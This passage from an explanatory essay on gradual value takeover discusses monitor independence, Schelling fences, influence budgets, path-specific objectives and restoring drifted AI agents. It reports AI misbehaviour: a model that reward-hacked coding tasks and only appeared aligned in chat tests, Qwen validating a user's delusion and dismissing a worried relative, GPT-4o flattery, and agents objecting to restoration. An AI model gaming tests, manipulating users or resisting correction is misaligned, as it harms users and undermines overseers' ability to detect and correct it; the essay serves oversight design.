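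Adding a monitor helps only if it catches takeovers that the others miss. Two monitors that each miss 20 per cent of takeovers will together miss 4 per cent if their errors are independent, but still 20 per cent if they miss the same ones. AI monitors from different companies probably fall somewhere in between, because the companies train them on much of the same public text.

Training can also improve a model's test results without improving the behaviour the test is meant to measure. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model became misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made it look aligned in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A monitor should therefore include questions and tasks unlike those used in training.

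An internal measurement can stop being an independent check on a model if the operator recalculates it after retraining. The Assistant Axis starts from the model's ordinary answers, so if retraining has changed them, the altered persona becomes the baseline for the new axis. Keeping the old axis preserves the original baseline, but after extensive retraining that direction may no longer mean the same thing.

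Sometimes the host helps design its own monitor. Ada, the agent that Tanner measured, also contributed to the research, and Tanner rated the quality of its answers himself. He acknowledges both as limitations and asks others to repeat the work. Some of his measurements, such as the distribution of opening words, don't depend on anyone's opinion, but choosing what to measure is still a matter of judgment.

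Human monitors can lose their independence through everyday use of the same AI system. If a couple use the same chatbot and their values shift by the same amount in the same direction, each will think the other hasn't changed. A colleague who reads the same AI-written summaries every morning may also miss the change. At least one monitor should be someone who doesn't use the system and has no stake in whether the host does.

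The chatbot itself is the least independent monitor a user can consult. In one of Lu and colleagues' staged conversations, a user came to believe that they were discovering a new theory of AI consciousness, and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. When the user again brought up a concerned relative, the only monitor the conversation hadn't influenced, Qwen replied that "she can't see what you see".

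## Interrupting a takeover and restoring the host

An alarm helps only if someone can act on it, and by the time it sounds, the host may prefer its new values to the old ones. An interruption is therefore easiest to arrange before the values change, while the host can still agree to it.

### Gandhi and the pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. He then gets an offer of $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. With 99 per cent of his reluctance left, he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and the money could save lives. He accepts, and then gets the same offer again.

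Suppose the original Gandhi would choose to stop after five pills, with $5 million and 95 per cent of his pacifism. The decision about the sixth pill falls to 95-per-cent Gandhi, who cares a little less about pacifism and thinks 90 per cent would be fine. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with losing another 5 points of pacifism, he keeps taking pills until he is killing people in the streets.

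Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but then he would give up $1 million to avoid a change that hardly anyone would notice. Alexander suggests a *Schelling fence*, an arbitrary point that Gandhi treats as a special dividing line. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. He could also give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth.

The fence changes what Gandhi compares. Without it, 95-per-cent Gandhi compares himself with 94-per-cent Gandhi, and $1 million easily outweighs the difference, but with the fence he compares staying at 95 per cent with breaking his only credible commitment, after which he would probably slide to 0 per cent. Alexander's everyday example is a man playing a computer game late at night. Ten more minutes seem harmless at midnight and just as harmless at 12:10. If he treats midnight as the only limit he is likely to keep,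 his choice is between going to bed and playing all night.

An oath restrains Gandhi only while he still dreads the end of the slope, so he has to swear to stop near the start. The friend's threat should work for longer, because it depends only on him wanting his possessions back. The possessions must also be worth more to him than his net gain from the next pill. If the sixth pill brings him $1 million and takes away pacifism that he now values at $200,000, they must be worth more than $800,000 to him. The pills also shouldn't affect how much he values what he could lose. A threat to cancel his donation to a peace charity, for example, would get weaker with every pill.

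The line can be renegotiated. Alexander notes that 95-per-cent Gandhi will be eager to make the same kind of commitment at 90 per cent, for reasons about as good as the original Gandhi's. The line is more likely to hold if moving it requires the agreement of someone who hasn't taken the pills. Moving a line once doesn't always lead to collapse, though. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without much trouble, and Alexander suggests that tradition may have turned this exception to free speech into a new line.

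A waiting period can slow renegotiation. If Gandhi can move his line by only 5 points at a time and must wait 60 days before each move, getting from 100 per cent to zero takes 20 moves and 1,200 days. That won't stop him, but it gives his friends more than three years to notice.

It is harder to set a limit on a gradual takeover than on Gandhi's pills, because Gandhi knows when he takes a pill and how much it will change him. A chatbot user doesn't know when her values are changing or by how much, so her limit has to be based on something she can measure. She could agree with her sister that she will stop using the chatbot for a month if her answers to a dated questionnaire ever move by more than 10 points. The operator of a coding agent could use separate software that blocks every twentieth edit to the instruction file until a person has compared the file with the original.

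### Directives that patients write while well

Psychiatry already uses commitments of this kind. In a *psychiatric advance directive*, a person who is well states which treatments she wants if she later becomes too ill to decide. Some people also ask their doctors to overrule any objections they make while ill. Few patients write a directive without help. In a French randomised trial, some patients could write one with support from peer workers, who had experienced mental illness themselves. These patients had fewer compulsory hospital admissions than those who received the usual care. The support may itself have reduced admissions, so we can't attribute the difference to the directive alone.

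An advance directive normally takes effect when a clinician judges that the patient has lost the capacity to decide. After a gradual takeover, the host may reason as clearly as ever, so a commitment it made beforehand needs another trigger, such as a fixed date or a measured difference from an old record of its values.

Psychiatric patients also often recover, and can then say whether they are glad their doctors followed the directive. A host may never return to its old values, so it may never be able to confirm this. This is a reason to keep advance commitments mild. If the alarm was false, a month's break does little harm, but an order to undo a religious conversion could do a great deal.

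### A budget for influence

Instead of relying on the user to stop, designers could limit how far a system may move her. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, compare a system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀, such as one that intervenes as little as possible. They write θₜ for the user's preferences at step t and measure the system's influence as

Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀)

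where d is a measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if it stays within two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

They describe B as a budget for cumulative influence and δ_max as a limit on the speed of change. But δ_max limits distance, because Δ(t) measures how far the user has moved by step t, not how far she moves during that step.

For example, suppose her preferences are a single number that would stay at 0 under the baseline, and the system raises it by 0.01 per step. After 100 steps, the distance is 1 and the sum is 0.01 + 0.02 + … + 1, or 50.5. If a designer set δ_max to 0.02, intending to allow twice this speed, the system would exceed the limit at the third step. If δ_max were 1, the system could move her the whole distance in a single step.

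The limit Kanwal and Tran wrote down is more useful here than a true speed limit, which would restrict how much the gap between π and π₀ may change from one step to the next. A speed limit on its own would be little use against gradual takeover, because a shift of 0.01 per step could continue indefinitely.

Their budget also depends heavily on when the change happens:

| What the system does over 100 steps | Distance at the end | Cumulative sum |
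|---|---|---|
| Moves her by 0.01 at every step | 1 | 50.5 |
| Moves her by 1 at step 1 and keeps her there | 1 | 100 |
| Leaves her alone, then moves her by 1 at step 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves her by 1 at step 1 and back at step 2 | 0 | 1 |

She ends up in the same place in the first three cases, but they use very different amounts of the budget. The sum grows with both the size of a change and how long it lasts. If she stays at 1, the sum rises by 1 at every later step, so even a welcome and permanent change will eventually exceed any fixed budget. A designer would have to choose B for a particular length of time.

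Another weakness is that Δ(t) compares averages. If the system moves half of its users by +1 and the other half by −1, the average shift is 0 and the formula detects no influence. Averaging the distance each user moved would give 1, but nobody can observe how a particular user would have developed under the baseline. A company could randomly assign users to the two policies and compare how widely preferences spread in each group. This would reveal that users had moved apart, but would miss a case in which they swapped places.

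Kanwal and Tran leave B, δ_max, the distance measure and the baseline for others to choose, and they don't test the proposal on users. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for educational software. They accept that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path is harmful, as in addiction. Another of their constraints requires the user to be largely satisfied with how things went, judged by her final preferences. A successful takeover would easily meet that requirement, so preventing one depends mostly on the limits on influence.

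### Removing the incentive

Limiting a system's influence still leaves it with a reason to use all the influence it is allowed. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims to remove that reason. It calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what outcome would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The method trains a system on the rewards its actions produce, excluding any produced through the actions' effects on the delicate part.

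Write Z for the delicate part, a for the action under consideration and ā for a default action. The two ways of scoring a are

ordinary score: U(a, Z as it would be after a)

path-specific score: U(a, Z as it would be after ā)

Changing Z can't raise an action's path-specific score, because the calculation always uses the Z that the default would have produced.

In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores the short way as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. It gives up 9 in reward to avoid using the person as a means. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, so it still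 responds to changes it didn't seek.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated recommender systems that chose among ten types of article for ten types of user. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and copies of the best-performing recommenders periodically replaced the worst. The researchers tried three estimates of how users' preferences would have developed by default. With each estimate, the method slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to the training time.

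The drift slowed but didn't stop. Even random recommendations caused some, because users grew to like whatever they were shown. The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. For example, if the articles a user finds most interesting also radicalise him, a recommender that isn't optimised to change his politics will still radicalise him by showing him those articles.

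The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Designers need a causal model of the user and a way to observe her beliefs, and they must decide which parts of her are delicate. Experiments alone can't establish the quantities needed to compute the score, except for effects that take a single step.

A simpler option is to add terms to the objective, as Carroll and colleagues did with their long-horizon recommender, which reduced its engagement by about 30 per cent. In a more realistic test, they trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices, without access to the users' true preferences. The sum of their three measures was 15.52 with the added terms and 3.36 without them. Some improvement was to be expected, because they had trained the recommender on those same measures. A company using this method would have to accept lower engagement, which a company that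 sells advertising has a strong reason to avoid.

Changing a system's objective may do little to stop text that spreads between users and chatbots, since no designer intended it to spread. *Persona Parasitology* suggests keeping such text out of training data and changing chatbots' memory and their willingness to adopt a character the user describes, both of which the personas seem to need. It also warns that a remedy could do more harm than the personas do, since removing all personality from chatbots would be a loss to everyone and training them to deny having a persona might backfire.

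### Restoring an AI agent

If an agent has changed only in its context, the operator can end the session and start a new one with the original instructions. The new session shouldn't include the old record, because several of the models Menon and colleagues tested continued the drift in a record they inherited. The operator should also restore everything the agent could have altered since the reference date, including its saved files, memories and tools, because Tallam's agent kept much of its change when only its self-description was restored.

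A full restoration also discards anything useful the agent has learned. To avoid this, an operator might look for the edit that caused the trouble by repeated halving, as programmers do. They test the version halfway through the history, then halfway through whichever half contains the fault, and so on. For 200 edits this takes about eight tests. The method works well if one edit is to blame. After a gradual takeover, however, every edit may have contributed a little, and the search would find only the edit at which the agent crossed the tester's threshold. Removing that edit would leave almost all of the change in place. It would be safer to restore the original file and add the useful lessons back in small batches, comparing the agent with the original after each one.

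A restored agent will drift again if the process that changed it is still running. In the example where the host's score rose by 0.01 per step, a cumulative-sum alarm went off at step 57. If the operator restores the host after every alarm and changes nothing else, the alarm will go off every 57 steps, and the host's score will never be more than 0.57 from where it started. Regular restoration can therefore limit a drift that nobody knows how to stop, as long as the operator can accept losing 57 steps of learning each time.

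Undoing changes to a model's weights requires a saved copy of the earlier model. OpenAI had one when it withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Restoring the earlier version repaired the model but did nothing for anyone the update had already influenced.

Without a suitable copy, an operator can *steer* the model by adjusting its activations as it works. In the earlier two-number example, the activation (4, 1) had a flattery reading of 3.2, while plain answers averaged −0.4. To bring the reading down to that average, the operator moves the activation back by 3.6 along the flattery direction, (0.6, 0.8):

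(4, 1) − 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.84, −1.88)

Steering every answer strongly can make a model less capable. Lu and colleagues tested a gentler method, which adjusts the model's activations only when their reading on the Assistant Axis leaves its normal range. This roughly halved the rate of harmful answers to prompts that tried to draw the model into a harmful character, with little effect on scores in tests of general ability.

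However, steering corrects only the directions someone has thought to measure. It also leaves the weights and the context unchanged, so the model's earlier tendencies should return when the steering stops.

### Breaks, other people and exit

Nobody can restore a person from a copy, but it is possible to interrupt whatever is influencing her. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised study in which people lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing. A break can therefore change people's opinions, at least while it lasts. This doesn't mean they returned to the opinions they held before joining Facebook, and some of the effect may have come from reading less news of any kind. There seems to be no similar trial for people whose values a chatbot has shifted.

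A break from the chatbot is more likely to help if the person spends it with people who knew her before, since they can remind her what she used to care about and why. Someone who spends the break alone may miss the chatbot and return to it.

People can also try to recreate an AI companion they have lost. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, describes research by Jaime Banks on the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. Some users tried to bring their companion back on another service, while others grieved as if for a death. How they responded depended partly on whether they saw the companion as part of the app or as something they could move.

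Lai recommends that companies plan for a model's shutdown by offering archives, continued access for those who want it, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to another model. These measures would probably make the loss easier to bear, but during a takeover they could also preserve the influence that the shutdown would have ended. An archive that the person can read but not talk to would provide a record without restarting the conversation.

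### When users fought to keep GPT-4o

A host is hardest to restore when it objects to being restored, and users' resistance to the withdrawal of GPT-4o shows how difficult such an objection is to interpret. Protests brought the model back in August 2025, and OpenAI later gave about two weeks' notice before retiring it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. If that is right, users' attachment protects the model whether or not it is good for them.

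The protesters gave many reasons. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the campaign's hashtag. About 23,000 of them gave an explicit reason for keeping the model, and a post could count under two headings:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
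| Its style and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11.4% |

The exact shares are uncertain because Wu is an independent researcher who used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts. The hashtag also leaves out people who were glad to see the model go or didn't care. Still, the campaign was clearly about more than emotional attachment. In Lai's smaller set of posts from August 2025, about 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks.

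Some users objected mainly to having no say. Lai found words such as "forced" or "imposed" in 31 posts, and 52 per cent of these also made claims about rights, compared with 15 per cent of posts with little or no such language. Thirty-one posts are too few for a firm conclusion, and people who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to write "forced". Comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English-speaking users, include requests for a choice, such as one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again.

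OpenAI had also begun to intervene in conversations while GPT-4o was still available. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. This might interrupt a harmful exchange, but it also overrides the user's choice when she may care about it most. According to Wu, about 8 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about interventions of this general kind.

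None of this shows that GPT-4o had taken over anyone's values. People will object to losing a useful tool whether or not it has changed their values. Suppose GPT-4o had taken over the values of 5 per cent of its users, and that 90 per cent of those users and 60 per cent of the rest objected to its withdrawal. Only about 7 per cent of the objectors would have had their values taken over. An objection would therefore be slight evidence of a takeover, and a poor reason to dismiss what any particular user says.

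Knowing what these users wanted before they started using the model would be more informative, but the posts don't show this. If a woman wrote in 2023 that she would never let software replace her friends, and now campaigns to keep a chatbot as her only friend, she has changed in a way that a man protesting about his workflow has not.

### Whose consent counts?

Whether to restore a working AI agent should normally depend on its operator's consent. If the agent objects, the operator should read its reasons, because the agent may have noticed that the old instructions were wrong. But the objection shouldn't be a veto, since an agent that had been taken over would probably object too. *Persona Parasitology* similarly says that people have no general right to ignore a chatbot persona's arguments, but should stay on their guard.

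With people, stopping an influence is different from reversing its effects. If a company believes a model is harming users, it can withdraw the model without each user's agreement, just as a carmaker can recall a faulty car. It still owes users notice, an explanation and a copy of their conversations. Neither the users nor the company can judge the decision neutrally, and the company may also save money by retiring an old model, so someone with no stake in the outcome should review the evidence of harm.

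Changing a person's values back is much more intrusive and should require her consent at the time. Kanwal and Tran point out that bioethicists treat some preferences produced by coercion or illness as less than autonomous. Someone who is delusional and in danger may therefore need treatment she refuses, with the usual medical safeguards. But most people whose values have shifted gradually are neither ill nor under threat.

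Forced restoration would also often be a mistake. In the earlier example of a perfect detector of large changes, 50 of the 51 people it flagged had changed for ordinary reasons. Restoring all 51 by force would override 50 people's legitimate values to undo one takeover. Asking them all to take a month's break would impose on them far less, and those who had agreed to a break in advance would only be keeping a promise.

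By making a commitment in advance, a host can give her earlier self a say in what happens later, but not control over it. She can authorise a break from the optimising process, choose who will talk to her, and make sure that she sees her old reasons again. If she still prefers her new values after this, she should be free to keep them, even though some takeovers will persist.
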